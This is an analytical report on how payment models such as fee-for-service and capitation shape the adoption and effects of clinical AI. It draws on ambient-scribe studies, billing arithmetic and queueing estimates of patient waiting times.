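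Independent practices face financial pressure too. In November, Willie Underwood III, president of the American Medical Association (AMA), complained about declining Medicare payment and rising practice costs (AMA, *AMA president calls on physicians to reimagine the future of medicine*). With Medicare's rate due to fall again in 2027, a practice might use AI to fit in extra visits and make up the loss.

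### How doctors respond to fees

When fees fall, some doctors may provide more care to reach a target income, while others may provide less because the extra work is no longer worth it. *Factors associated with geographic variation in cost per episode of care* describes a long debate among economists over which response is stronger.

The best evidence here suggests that lower fees reduce care. In 1997, Medicare merged the regions it used to adjust payments for local costs, so fees rose in some areas and fell in others for reasons unrelated to how doctors there practiced. Using this change, Clemens and Gottlieb (*Do Physicians’ Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, 2014) found that a 2% increase in fees led, on average, to a 3% increase in care. The effect was much larger for elective procedures such as cataract surgery than for less discretionary services.

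Cuts in doctors' fees reduced visits by Medicaid patients relative to privately insured patients and shifted care from doctors' offices to emergency and outpatient departments, according to *A science impact framework to measure impact beyond journal metrics*. A practice that loses money on Medicare might therefore use AI to see more privately insured patients, which would raise its throughput without improving access for people on Medicare.

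This evidence weakens the claim that falling fees drive doctors to see more patients, but it supports the skeptics' view that doctors would use AI to fit in more visits. If AI cuts a level 3 visit from 20 minutes to 18, the payment per minute rises from $4.76 to $5.29, or about 11%. For a doctor deciding whether to add a visit, that works much like a higher fee. Clemens and Gottlieb's estimate suggests that AI would increase the number of visits, but it can't predict by how much because they studied changes in price rather than time.

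Payment also affects which treatment patients get. *Physician Incentives and Treatment Choices in Heart Attack Management* compares private insurance plans that pay doctors different amounts for the same services. Invasive treatment made up a considerably larger share of treatment in plans that paid more for it, even after accounting for diagnoses and providers. In *Custom-made health-care*, a laboratory experiment, physicians provided more services to fee-for-service patients than to those covered by a fixed payment. Neither result shows by itself that the extra care was useless, since a fixed payment can also lead doctors to do too little.

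Economists use the term "supplier-induced demand" for care that patients seek only because a doctor has steered them toward it. According to *Competition and physician-induced demand in a healthcare market with regulated price*, the health economist Thomas McGuire defined it narrowly, as a doctor persuading a patient to use more care than the doctor believes is in the patient's interest. Under this definition, recommending a test that the doctor believes is in the patient's interest doesn't count.

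In McGuire's model, a doctor values income but feels uncomfortable about misleading patients. The doctor recommends unnecessary care until the discomfort outweighs the extra money. AI could lead doctors to recommend more of it by shortening visits, because each unnecessary follow-up would then earn them more per hour. A software recommendation might also make a doubtful follow-up easier to justify, though that is speculation.

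An increase in care after an increase in supply doesn't prove that doctors induced the demand. *Supply and demand in physician markets*, a study of family doctors in Australia, distinguishes demand that doctors create from visits patients make because appointments are easier to get. A rise in visits after a clinic adopts AI is ambiguous in the same way. When new patients wait a month on average, a clinic can fill a new opening without persuading anyone to come. If visits rise but the wait for a first appointment stays the same, the clinic may be filling its openings with follow-ups, some of them unnecessary.

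### More patients, higher bills or less attention

Throughput is the number of patients a clinician or clinic handles in a given time. Critics of throughput often confuse three possible effects of AI. It may let a doctor see more patients, which improves access. It may let the practice bill more for the same patients, which raises costs for them and their insurers. Or it may leave each patient with less attention, which lowers the quality of care.

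These outcomes don't have to occur together. In the illustration, the doctor can see 22 patients without talking less to each if the two minutes saved come entirely from typing. If the clinic then cuts visits to 15 minutes, each patient loses three minutes of the doctor's time. Billing at higher levels doesn't change the conversation but may raise the patient's share of the bill, which can also reduce access for people who already skip care because of its cost.

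Less attention can lead to worse decisions. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett found that doctors became more likely to prescribe opioids for pain as the workday went on, according to the newsletter Offcall. Their finding is an association and doesn't involve AI, but it suggests that adding visits at the end of the day could carry a risk that patient counts wouldn't measure.

Caroline Pearson, executive director of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, said in an interview with Shryock (2026) for *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* that seeing more patients "would be great" if it improved access. She worries instead about AI that increases revenue per visit without bringing in more patients or improving their health. Fees are generally based on a clinician's time and effort, but running software one more time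 costs very little, so a provider can bill for the same service many times at low cost. Pearson says this is already happening with remote patient monitoring.

Pearson is right that the skeptics often treat a busier clinic as a failure. Someone who has waited a month would probably prefer an 18-minute visit this week to a 20-minute visit next month. But her answer doesn't fully address Warraich's concern. A doctor could see more patients and keep their blood pressure under control but still leave them feeling rushed. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on how much patients value the conversation, which billing data can't show.

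At the HLTH panel, Ami Bhatt, chief medical officer of the wearable device company WHOOP, also proposed improving access by supporting patients continuously between visits, which could leave more appointments for people whose conditions are getting worse. WHOOP would benefit from that kind of care, but the larger difficulty is getting someone to pay for it. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, developed a program for high blood pressure that combined home readings and algorithms with patient navigators supervised by pharmacists. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), the program showed promise but was hard to expand, partly because it had no sustainable source of payment.

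### What would prove the skeptics wrong

Anyone with access to a practice's contracts could check whether its providers earn money for each service. That claim would be wrong for a practice that receives fixed payments and pays its doctors a salary with no volume target. Even in such a practice, the Kaiser nurses' complaints suggest that managers may want shorter patient contacts to save on staff.

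Researchers can test whether AI saves time by watching clinicians work with and without it. AI would save no time if checking its output took as long as the original task. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional nurse, Susan, who spends much of a night shift looking for errors in AI summaries and orders. Wells and Park based Susan on the experiences of real nurses, so her story shows how the time savings could disappear but not how often they do.

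Payment rules, rather than doctors' behavior, determine whether anyone pays for a longer conversation. Time-based billing already covers some longer conversations. The claim that extra time otherwise goes unpaid would be false if insurers paid for small amounts of it, or if employers tied a substantial part of doctors' pay to patients' experience.

The prediction that practices will use the time AI saves for more visits or higher bills is the most important step to test. Researchers would need to compare practices that adopt AI with similar ones that don't, and track visits, billing levels, visit length and working hours. The skeptics would be wrong if visits and bills rose no faster at practices with AI than at the others, while their visits got longer or their doctors worked shorter hours. A rise in visits alone would confirm the prediction but could still help people waiting for care.

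Attention is the hardest outcome to measure, but one study recorded eye contact. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), observers timed nine clinicians at a Singapore medical center across 169 consultations. With the scribe, documentation took 4.5 minutes instead of 5.3, and the share of the consultation spent in eye contact rose from about 70% to 77%. The length of the consultation didn't change significantly. Multiplying the average length by the average share gives roughly 8.4 minutes of eye contact instead of 8.0, a gain of about 25 seconds per patient.

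Doctors at The Permanente Medical Group, part of Kaiser, spent less time on notes and less time per appointment when they used AI scribes, according to the American Medical Association's *AI scribes save 15,000 hours and restore the human side of medicine*. A Kaiser researcher said the scribe also supported face-to-face contact. A shorter appointment can therefore include as much attention to the patient as before if the doctor spends less time typing.

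Clinics may take months to change their schedules and productivity targets after adopting a tool, so early results could miss any later drop in the attention doctors give patients. The last step of the skeptics' argument would be wrong if, after those changes, patients still got as much of the doctor's attention and rated their visits as highly.

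## How each way of paying providers shapes their use of AI

On this third view, the effect of AI depends on how a clinic is paid. The same program could shorten the waiting list at one clinic and raise the bills at another. An insurer could therefore widen access by changing its contracts, even if the software stayed the same.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute makes this case at length in *Payment for Clinical AI*, a report on a closed workshop it held in May 2026. The institute invited senior people from health systems, insurers, technology developers, investment firms, universities and federal agencies, and kept their remarks anonymous. The report records what well-informed people, some of whom make or buy these tools, expect to happen, but it doesn't measure the effects of any payment method.

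### High blood pressure under three kinds of payment

The workshop used high blood pressure as its example because it is easy to measure and treatable with established drugs, yet fewer than one in four American adults with the condition have it under control. Without AI, a patient records readings at home and brings them to a visit, where a clinician adjusts the medicine. With assistive AI, software tracks the readings between visits and suggests dose changes, which a clinician must approve. With autonomous AI, the software changes the dose itself, and clinicians oversee the system instead of each decision.

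Autonomous care is the least tested. The Peterson Health Technology Institute cites randomized trials in which assistive software improved adherence to treatment guidelines and lowered blood pressure. For autonomous software, it cites a 24-week pilot with no comparison group, in which patients received lifestyle advice, not drug doses.

The institute rates fee-for-service a good fit for care without AI, a partial fit for assistive AI and a poor fit for autonomous AI. Under performance pay, an insurer adjusts a provider's fees according to quality or spending targets. The institute discusses performance pay and capitation only in general terms, and the last two columns of the table apply that reasoning to blood pressure.

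| Type of care | Fee-for-service | Performance pay | Capitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | The practice earns a fee per visit, and clinicians' hours limit the number of visits. | The practice earns the same fees, plus a bonus if enough patients reach their target. | Income is fixed and each visit is a cost, so the practice gains by keeping visits down. |
| Assistive AI | Reviewing doses takes time from billable visits. If the software shortens visits, volume and total spending rise. | A bonus helps pay for the reviews, but the practice loses fees if patients come in less. | The practice gains if reviews cost less than the visits they replace. |
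| Autonomous AI | The practice loses visits. If insurers pay for each use of the software instead, volume can grow almost without limit at their expense. | More patients may reach their target, but the bonus may not cover the lost fees. | Visits fall and the practice keeps the savings. Patients lose if the software misses someone who needs to be seen. |

Suppose a practice has 1,000 Medicare patients with high blood pressure, and each comes in four times a year for a level 3 visit. At $95.19 a visit, the practice earns $380,760 a year. If autonomous software replaces three of the four visits, the practice loses $285,570 of that revenue, and Medicare and the patients save the same amount. A bonus of $100 for each patient who reaches the blood pressure target would recover $40,000 if 400 more patients reached it. Under capitation at $50 per patient per month, the practice would receive $600,000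 a year with or without the software, and the software would save it the cost of providing 3,000 visits.

A fee-for-service practice with a waiting list could give those 3,000 appointments to other people, as optimists hope. It would still earn less from new patients, because one 30-minute first visit brings in $117.57, while three ten-minute blood pressure checks at level 3 bring in $285.57 in the same time.

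### Why fee-for-service both spreads AI and holds it back

The Peterson Health Technology Institute argues that fee-for-service discourages providers from investing in AI but will also increase spending on it. Both claims can be true because they concern different tools. A practice has good reason to buy software that adds visits or supports higher bills, and to avoid software that treats its patients without a visit.

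Sharif Vakili, a physician at Stanford, describes how fee-for-service payment can deter doctors from using AI in *Fee-for-service payment approach creates obstacles to AI adoption by physicians* (2026), an article from HFMA, an association of health care finance managers. A doctor who bills by time and uses AI to cut a visit from 30 minutes to 15 is paid less for the visit. At 2026 rates, Medicare pays $135.61 for a 30-minute visit with an existing patient and $59.45 for a 15-minute one. Two 15-minute visits therefore bring in $118.90, 12% less than a single 30-minute visit.

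If the doctor bills by complexity instead, and both short visits justify level 4, the half hour brings in $271.22, twice as much as before. The same software can cut a doctor's income or double it, depending on the billing method. Vakili's other objection, that software that treats patients "takes away your easy visits", holds under both methods.

Clinicians may not want to use assistive AI even when it works, because it can add work that takes time from visits they can bill. One clinician at the Peterson workshop complained that it "just ends up dropping more work on clinicians".

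The tools that hospitals have adopted fit this explanation fairly well. In a 2025 national survey of 2,203 hospitals, 73% used AI to write notes during visits, 53% to simplify or automate billing, and 45% to suggest billing codes (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Some makers of ambient scribes now advertise the extra revenue. *Policy brief*, a paper on scribes and coding, quotes one company's claim that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance".

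But 70% of the hospitals also used AI to predict which inpatients would get worse, and these predictions don't generate an extra bill. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed price for most admissions, so a hospital can save money by preventing a complication. None of the survey's 16 uses involves treating patients in place of visits, so the survey can't show whether hospitals are avoiding tools that do this.

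### Paying for the care or for the result

*Artificial intelligence in the clinic: Don't pay for the tool, pay for the care* (Vakili and colleagues, NEJM Catalyst, March 2026) proposes that insurers pay physicians for care delivered through an approved AI-assisted process, rather than for a software license or for minutes. The payment would depend on the complexity of the care, so a doctor who finished in half the time would receive the same amount. Over time, insurers could tie the payment to patients' health.

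Under the proposal, the doctor would stay responsible for the patient. Katie Gilfillan, who directs work on payment reform at HFMA, therefore prefers it to Medicare's new ACCESS model, which she thinks could shift chronic care to technology companies.

The price is hard to set because doctors who receive the full fee for half the work can see twice as many patients, which raises total spending. Participants in the Peterson workshop wanted the price of AI-assisted care to fall over time, but they also warned that providers might respond to lower rates by avoiding AI or moving to more profitable services. A fee between half the full fee and the full fee could split the gain between doctors and insurers. At $95 for a 15-minute visit instead of $135.61 for a 30-minute one, the doctor would earn 40% more per half hour and the insurer would pay 30% less per visit. Total spending would still rise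 if the doctor used the freed time to see another patient, but it would pay for two patients instead of one.

In a January 2026 Health Affairs article, Sita Kottilil and Amol Navathe argue for basing payment on the outcomes insurers want instead of on inputs such as clinicians' time and skill. Navathe, a former vice chair of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, told Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, that because software costs so little to run, a price based on human labor can be far too high and encourage overuse.

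Navathe compares AI with prescription drugs. Once a company has developed a drug, another dose is cheap to make, and the price reflects the cost of research and what buyers will pay. Insurers discourage unnecessary use by charging patients part of the price. Unlike drugs, AI products can change after they reach the market, which makes it hard to set a fixed price that reflects their value. Navathe therefore wants regulators to require evidence that a product meaningfully improves care, and thinks Congress may have to give Medicare new authority to consider that evidence.

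Charging patients would be a poor way to limit AI use if the aim is access, since cost already keeps many people from care. Paying for outcomes could work for blood pressure, which a payer can measure, though a practice might prefer patients whose blood pressure is easy to control. The Peterson Health Technology Institute thinks paying for outcomes would be harder in most primary care, where patients have several conditions and see several providers. Diagnosis may be harder still, because when software correctly finds nothing wrong, there is no improvement in the patient's health to pay for.

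### Have ACOs and capitated providers been slow?

If payment explains how providers use AI, providers with fixed budgets should be the first to adopt tools that replace visits. The Peterson Health Technology Institute concedes that adoption has been slower than expected even among these providers. Its main evidence is a national survey of 276 organizations with ACO contracts. Only a third of them had adopted digital technology for what the institute calls a high-priority chronic condition.

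The survey is less relevant to AI than that description suggests. *Provision of Digital Health Technologies for Opioid Use Disorder Treatment* (Miller-Rosales, Morden and colleagues, 2023) covers remote therapy and symptom tracking, online peer support, and programs that deliver cognitive behavioral therapy, all for opioid addiction. The organizations answered between October 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The survey also included no providers outside ACOs, so it can't show that ACOs were slower than other providers.

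Miller-Rosales and colleagues found that about three-quarters of respondents whose organizations used at least one of the tools had an addiction specialist, compared with 19% of the rest. Organizations seem to have added the technology to care they already offered, rather than using it to fill gaps in care. The researchers didn't ask why others held back, but suggest that these organizations may have been waiting for randomized studies or clearer local demand.

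Newer hospital surveys suggest that ACO members adopt more AI than other hospitals. *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Chen and Yan, 2026) used 2025 data to examine generative AI and two kinds of predictive software. Hospitals in ACOs were 18 to 22 percentage points more likely to use each kind both inside and outside their electronic records, after adjustment for size, ownership, membership in a larger system and other differences.

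Some of this gap probably reflects the kind of hospital that joins an ACO. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, counted how many alternatives to ordinary fee-for-service each hospital took part in, from none to four. In 2024, 47% of hospitals with none used generative AI or planned to within a year, compared with 81% of those with four. After adjustment for other differences, including the company that supplied their electronic records, each additional payment model was associated with an increase of only 2.6 percentage points, or about 10 points across all four, compared with 34 before adjustment.

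Participation in an ACO is also a crude measure of how a hospital gets paid, since ACO members still bill for each service. *AI Adoption and Hospital Performance* (Aydin, Agac and colleagues, 2026) used the share of revenue from each kind of contract at up to 2,979 hospitals in 2022. Hospitals that used more AI received a larger share of their revenue through capitation and shared-risk contracts, but AI use had no clear link to the share from ACO contracts. The study adjusted only for the number of beds, and its measure of AI covered uses such as staff scheduling that have little to do with diagnosis.

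These studies undercut the claim that ACOs have been slow to adopt AI. They don't confirm that payment is the reason ACOs adopt it, and none of them separates tools that replace visits from tools that support them. A hospital that bought only an ambient scribe would count as a user of generative AI in the Chen and Yan data, although a scribe is useful under any kind of payment.

### Why a fixed payment may not be enough

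The most convincing explanation for slow adoption is that few providers depend on fixed payments. In the data Aydin and colleagues used, capitation averaged 1.6% of a hospital's patient revenue and shared-risk contracts averaged 2.2%. Becker's Hospital Review's *Systems eye greater participation in value-based care models* describes a survey of 101 hospital executives in which nearly 70% of organizations belonged to an ACO but few had substantial revenue at risk.

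A practice can't easily run one system of care for its capitated patients and another for everyone else. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with high blood pressure, if each avoided visit saves the practice $40 in staff time and supplies, the practice gains $40 per avoided visit from a capitated patient and loses $55.19 from a fee-for-service patient. If the freed appointments stay empty, about 58% of the patients would have to be under capitation before the practice broke even, even if the software were free. With 20% under capitation, the practice would lose about $108,000 a year.

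Savings can also go to someone other than the buyer. The practice pays for the software and staff training immediately, while better blood pressure control may prevent a stroke years later. By then, the patient may have a different insurer. The Peterson Health Technology Institute adds that when a patient's health improves after several kinds of treatment, it is hard to tell how much of the saving came from one product. That makes it difficult to write a contract that rewards the provider or the software company for the product's share.

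Doctors may resist AI even when their organization would gain from it. A former ACO executive at the workshop had found clinicians unwilling to change how they worked. Dranove and Garthwaite (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Health Care Value Chain*, argue that AI may depend on the support of physicians whose income and authority it threatens. They compare AI with the computer rules that insurers once used to decide whether a patient needed hospital care. Doctors complained that reviews under these rules took time and ignored what they knew about the patient. By the early 2000s, after a political backlash, insurers had largely stopped using such rules to withhold payment.

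Volume-based pay gives doctors another reason to resist AI, because they lose income when software replaces a visit, even if their employer has a fixed budget. Reid and colleagues found volume-based pay in most of the pay plans they studied.

### The risk of too little care

Capitation removes the reward for unnecessary visits, but it also lets a provider save money by withholding necessary ones. Using AI to screen out patients who don't need an appointment saves time for both the patients and the provider. If the threshold for an appointment is too high, the provider saves just as much by turning away patients who need care, and those patients may not learn of the mistake for months.

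Private Medicare Advantage plans, which receive a fixed amount per member from Medicare, show how software can serve that incentive. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) warns that algorithms used to decide on care after a hospital stay may override clinicians and deny care to older patients. It also cites a ProPublica investigation of an insurance algorithm that users could adjust to deny more requests, with promised savings of $3 for every $1 spent on it. These insurers were refusing to pay for care that someone else would provide. A medical group under capitation could use similar software on its own patients, and because it wouldn't need to submit a claim, there might be no formal denial to appeal.

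Fixed payments also leave an incentive to record more diagnoses, because added diagnosis codes can raise a plan's payment. Jain and colleagues describe allegations that screening tools added such codes to patients' records without leading to any further care.

A health system whose income is mostly fixed can clearly have reasons to buy AI that saves time. Kaiser Permanente is one such system, and it has adopted ambient scribes on a large scale. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* cites Kaiser's own finding that doctors who used the scribes saved 15,700 hours of documentation in a year compared with nonusers.

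Fixed payments did not, however, prevent a serious access problem in Kaiser's mental health care. In 2023, Kaiser agreed to a $200 million settlement with California's health plan regulator over violations of state mental health laws. According to NUHW, the union that represents its therapists in Northern California, Kaiser acknowledged in the settlement that it had too few mental health providers and that patients waited too long for individual therapy.

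In March 2026, about 2,400 of those therapists held a one-day strike, partly over AI. A licensed social worker in Oakland said Kaiser had moved her from triage, the first assessment of how urgently a patient needs care, to other duties (Chatterjee, *A strike by therapists spotlights a growing concern*, 2026). The union has since complained to the state that Kaiser's screening relies on algorithms and unlicensed clerical staff, according to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. Kaiser denies that it is replacing therapists with AI and says AI won't replace human assessment or make care decisions (Insurance Journal, *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns*, 2026). Management told employees that it had hired more mental health workers and that AI could help patients get care (Associated Press, *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern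 California over AI concerns*, 2026).

The union is negotiating a contract and Kaiser is defending itself, so neither account is enough to establish how the new screening affects access. If Kaiser moves licensed therapists from triage to treatment, patients could start therapy sooner. If it employs fewer therapists instead, or if the screening steers people away from care they need, access gets worse while costs fall. Waiting times for first and second therapy appointments and the number of urgent cases the screening missed would help distinguish these outcomes.

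## Whether time saved by AI becomes more appointments

Optimists and skeptics both expect practices to fill the time that AI saves, though they disagree about who benefits. Ambient scribes offer the best test so far. In the two main US studies, clinicians who used them had less than one extra visit a week.

### The two main US studies

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received access to an AI scribe. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among adopters with the change among non-adopters to remove trends common to both groups. It counted every clinician with access as an adopter, including those who rarely used the tool.

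For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation, a drop of 10%, and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. Their work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, too little to distinguish from no change. They had 0.49 more visits a week (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.81), an increase of 1.7%.

That gain is relative to non-adopters. Average weekly visits per clinician fell in both groups after the scribes arrived, from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among non-adopters. These averages don't show whether the health systems offered fewer appointments overall, which also depends on how many clinicians they employed.

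*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The 698 adopters had 0.80 more visits and billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than the others. The confidence interval for visits runs from 0.05 to 1.56, so the true effect could be close to zero or about three times the JAMA estimate. The two studies overlap, because 552 of the adopters in the JAMA study were from UCSF.

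The reported $3,044 a year that scribes bring in per physician comes from the UCSF study. An extra 1.81 RVUs a week adds up to 94.12 a year, and Medicare paid just under $32.35 per RVU in 2025. At the 2026 rate of $33.40, the same RVUs would bring in about $3,144. The calculation assumes that physicians see patients 52 weeks a year and that every insurer pays Medicare's rate. With 46 working weeks, the 2025 figure drops to about $2,690. Adopters also billed slightly more RVUs per visit, so not all of this money came from extra appointments.

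None of the health systems required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe, so the results show what clinicians do when the choice is largely theirs. A practice that raised its visit targets might get more appointments.

### What the randomized trials measured

In both studies, most or all adopters chose to use a scribe, and people who volunteer for a new tool may differ from those who don't. Random assignment avoids this problem, and *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) summarizes two randomized trials in outpatient clinics.

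Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to no scribe. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than those without a scribe, while those with DAX Copilot showed no significant difference. Neither product significantly changed after-hours work. Afshar and colleagues gave 66 practitioners access to a third scribe, Abridge, at randomly chosen points over 24 weeks. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day, and the practitioners reported less exhaustion.

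The trials support the claim that some scribes save time, but not that all of them do. Wolfe and Welsh report no results on the number of visits from either trial, so all the evidence that scribes lead to more appointments comes from studies without random assignment, and their results are mixed. For example, a three-month comparison of 125 Abridge users with 478 other clinicians found no significant change in the number or length of appointments.

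### Larger gains at single health systems

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) reports a much larger effect. It covers 1,868 physicians at an academic network with six hospitals that introduced the Abridge scribe in stages. Physicians didn't know exactly when they would get access, and nearly all used the scribe within 14 months, so self-selection is less of a concern than at UCSF. Visits rose by five or six a month per physician, or about 1.3 a week.

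The same paper, a conference draft from July 2026, reports an increase of approximately 20% in work RVUs, which count the clinician's effort but not practice expenses. The paper's own figures support an increase of only 15%, or 35 more units on an average of 226.8. Extra visits can't explain all of that, because six follow-up visits at the highest level, at 2.80 work RVUs each, would add only 16.8. The other 18 or so would have to come from higher billing levels, procedures and other services, or error in the estimate. Abridge gave the researchers administrative support.

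Riverside Health, a system in Virginia, reported an 11% rise in work RVUs about a year after it began using Abridge, according to MedCity News' *How One Health System Drove Revenue Gains with Ambient Listening* (2025). Riverside gave no comparison group, so the figure may include growth that would have happened anyway. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Virginia system sees improved clinician, patient experiences with Abridge partnership*, Riverside's visits also shifted toward higher billing levels, which raises work RVUs without adding appointments.

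Most evidence comes from academic centers, so a small pilot at McLeod Health, a nonacademic system in the Carolinas, is useful. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, Collier and colleagues, 2026) reports that visits by established patients rose 8.5% among 23 clinicians, from about 223 to 242 a month. McLeod's leaders had asked clinicians to use the time they saved to cut after-hours work, not to see more patients.

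The scribe probably didn't produce all 19 extra visits. It saved each clinician 3.6 hours a month, which would leave about 11 minutes for each extra visit and its note. After-hours documentation also appeared to fall by about two hours a month, which would leave even less time for them. Frost and colleagues had no control group and couldn't rule out a seasonal increase. They also analyzed only clinicians who used the scribe regularly and didn't count new patients.

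Enloe Health's claim in a poster (2025) that its scribe project added about 30,000 visits is even harder to accept. The project generated just over 13,000 notes, according to the same poster, so the scribe can hardly have added more than twice as many visits as it documented.

Small early effects might still grow. The most reliable estimates in the JAMA study cover only the first five months after adoption, so it could have missed slower changes. In a study of academic primary care at one health system, financial productivity had risen 1.5% by day 10 and 12.1% by day 50, according to I.M. Matters (2025). That measure combines visits with billing levels, and the researchers warned of selection bias.

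### Where the saved minutes went

The JAMA results give a rough estimate of how the time saved is used in an eight-hour clinic day. If visits fill the day and the extra ones are as long as the rest, a 1.7% increase in visits takes up about 8 of the 16 minutes saved on documentation. Total computer time fell by 2.6 minutes less than documentation time, so those minutes went to other work in the electronic record, such as answering messages or checking test results. About five minutes remain for longer conversations, breaks or an earlier finish. Given the confidence interval, the extra visits could take anywhere from 3 to 14 minutes.

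The table applies the same calculation to different groups of adopters. The last column is an estimate based on each group's visits before adoption.

| Adopters | Documentation minutes saved per 8 hours | Extra visits per week | Minutes the extra visits would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 26.9 | 0.18 (not significant) | 2 |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 | 0.67 | 13 |
| Surgical specialties | 7.0 | 0.37 (not significant) | 7 |
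| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 27.6 | 1.94 | 30 |
| Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half their visits | 27.3 | 1.02 | 16 |

Primary care clinicians saved more than twice as much time as medical specialists but had no significant increase in visits. If saved time automatically became appointments, primary care should have gained the most. Specialists may have had more open slots, or primary care clinicians may have had more messages to answer. Rotenstein and colleagues didn't measure how clinicians reallocated their time, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

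The result is more encouraging for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who already provide much of the care in places short of doctors. They had almost two more visits a week, an increase of about 6%. At Jefferson Health, clinicians in these roles saved 2.5 times as much time a day as physicians did, according to Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*.

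Some of the time saved goes to patients who already have an appointment. In the Singapore study that recorded more eye contact, Tan also timed the work for each patient, from preparation to the finished note. It took 13.2 minutes with the scribe and 13.7 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the difference was real, it would save about five minutes over a session of nine or ten patients, which isn't enough to see another one. The clinics had also booked appointments in advance, so the study couldn't have detected an increase in visits. In a separate survey of 39 patients, 27 said the doctor had focused on them more.

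Evidence is mixed on whether clinicians get more rest. After-hours computer work fell by up to 16.6% at Jefferson. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found no change in after-hours work at Sutter Health in California, where notes took less time and became longer. In the JAMA study, after-hours work didn't change significantly overall, but it fell by 6.2 minutes among women and 19.7 minutes among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

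Clinicians may feel less tired even if they don't finish earlier. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, surveyed volunteers at six health systems before and after 30 days of using an AI scribe. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of that drop the scribe caused, but the lower exhaustion in the Afshar trial makes some benefit likely.

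Clinicians may save less time than they think. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein, DeMasi et al., 2026) compared UCSF physicians' survey answers with their computer records. In the survey, 86.5% of physicians thought the scribe reduced their documentation time, but their answers had no overall link to the measured change. Physicians whose documentation time hadn't changed had a 31% predicted chance of reporting a significant decrease.

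An AI scribe can make a doctor's day easier without shortening it, because the doctor no longer has to remember each conversation. But a manager who relies on the survey might add patients to the schedule of a doctor who has no extra time. Adler-Milstein and colleagues warn that adding patients in this way could undo the gain in well-being.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

Clinicians at four of the five health systems in the JAMA study chose whether to use a scribe. Pearlman (2025) points out that early adopters of a new technology tend to differ from other people, which makes simple before-and-after comparisons unreliable. The JAMA adopters had about two more visits a week than the others from the start.

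Difference-in-differences removes stable differences between adopters and the comparison group, but not the effect of a change that happens at the same time as adoption. A doctor who decides to expand their practice might request a scribe for that reason, and the scribe's estimated effect would then include visits the doctor had already planned to add. The two groups followed similar trends before adoption, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

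Academic clinicians also see relatively few patients, because many of them teach or do research. A private practice doctor who sees 20 patients a day has about 100 visits a week, nearly four times as many as the average adopter in the JAMA study. That doctor would gain 1.7 visits a week if the effect is proportional to the number of visits, but only half a visit, or 0.5%, if the effect stays the same size.

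A busy practice could gain more than an academic clinic because its doctors write more notes and its pay plans often reward volume. But it could also gain less, because doctors who see 20 patients a day have probably learned to write notes quickly. In the study by Adler-Milstein and colleagues, most of the measured savings went to physicians who had been slow at documentation. Academic clinicians may also find it easier to add a visit, since their schedules are less likely to be full. The McLeod pilot can't settle the question because it had no comparison group.

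### What a small gain could do to a waiting list

If all of the roughly 839,000 U.S. physicians who treat patients could see 1.7% more patients, the effect would equal about 14,000 extra doctors, or a tenth of the shortage that HRSA projects for 2038.

The effect on waiting could be larger still when a clinic is nearly full. In a simple queue, patients arrive at random and join one line, and nobody gives up. The average wait is then proportional to:

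1 / (capacity − demand)

Suppose a clinic can see 100 patients in a given period and 98 ask for an appointment, leaving a gap of 2 between capacity and demand. Raising capacity by 1.7% widens the gap to 3.7, so the wait falls to 2/3.7 of its old length, a drop of 46%. The table starts from AMN Healthcare's average wait of 31 days and shows how much the result depends on demand and on how many clinicians benefit.

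| Situation | Capacity | Demand | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 98 | 31 days |
| Every clinician gains 1.7% | 101.7 | 98 | 17 days |
| One clinician in three gains 1.7% | 100.6 | 98 | 24 days |
| Every clinician gains 1.7%, and demand rises by 1 | 101.7 | 99 | 23 days |
| Every clinician gains 1.7%, and demand rises by 1.7 | 101.7 | 99.7 | 31 days |

The benefit is much smaller at a clinic with spare capacity. If demand starts at 90 instead of 98, the same gain in capacity shortens the wait by only 15%.

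Real appointment systems differ from this model in ways that mostly make the benefit smaller or slower. The formula gives the average wait after the backlog has settled, which can take years. A clinician with 28 visits a week and a 31-day wait has a backlog of about 124 people. If that backlog had been stable, one extra visit every two weeks would take nearly two and a half years to halve it.

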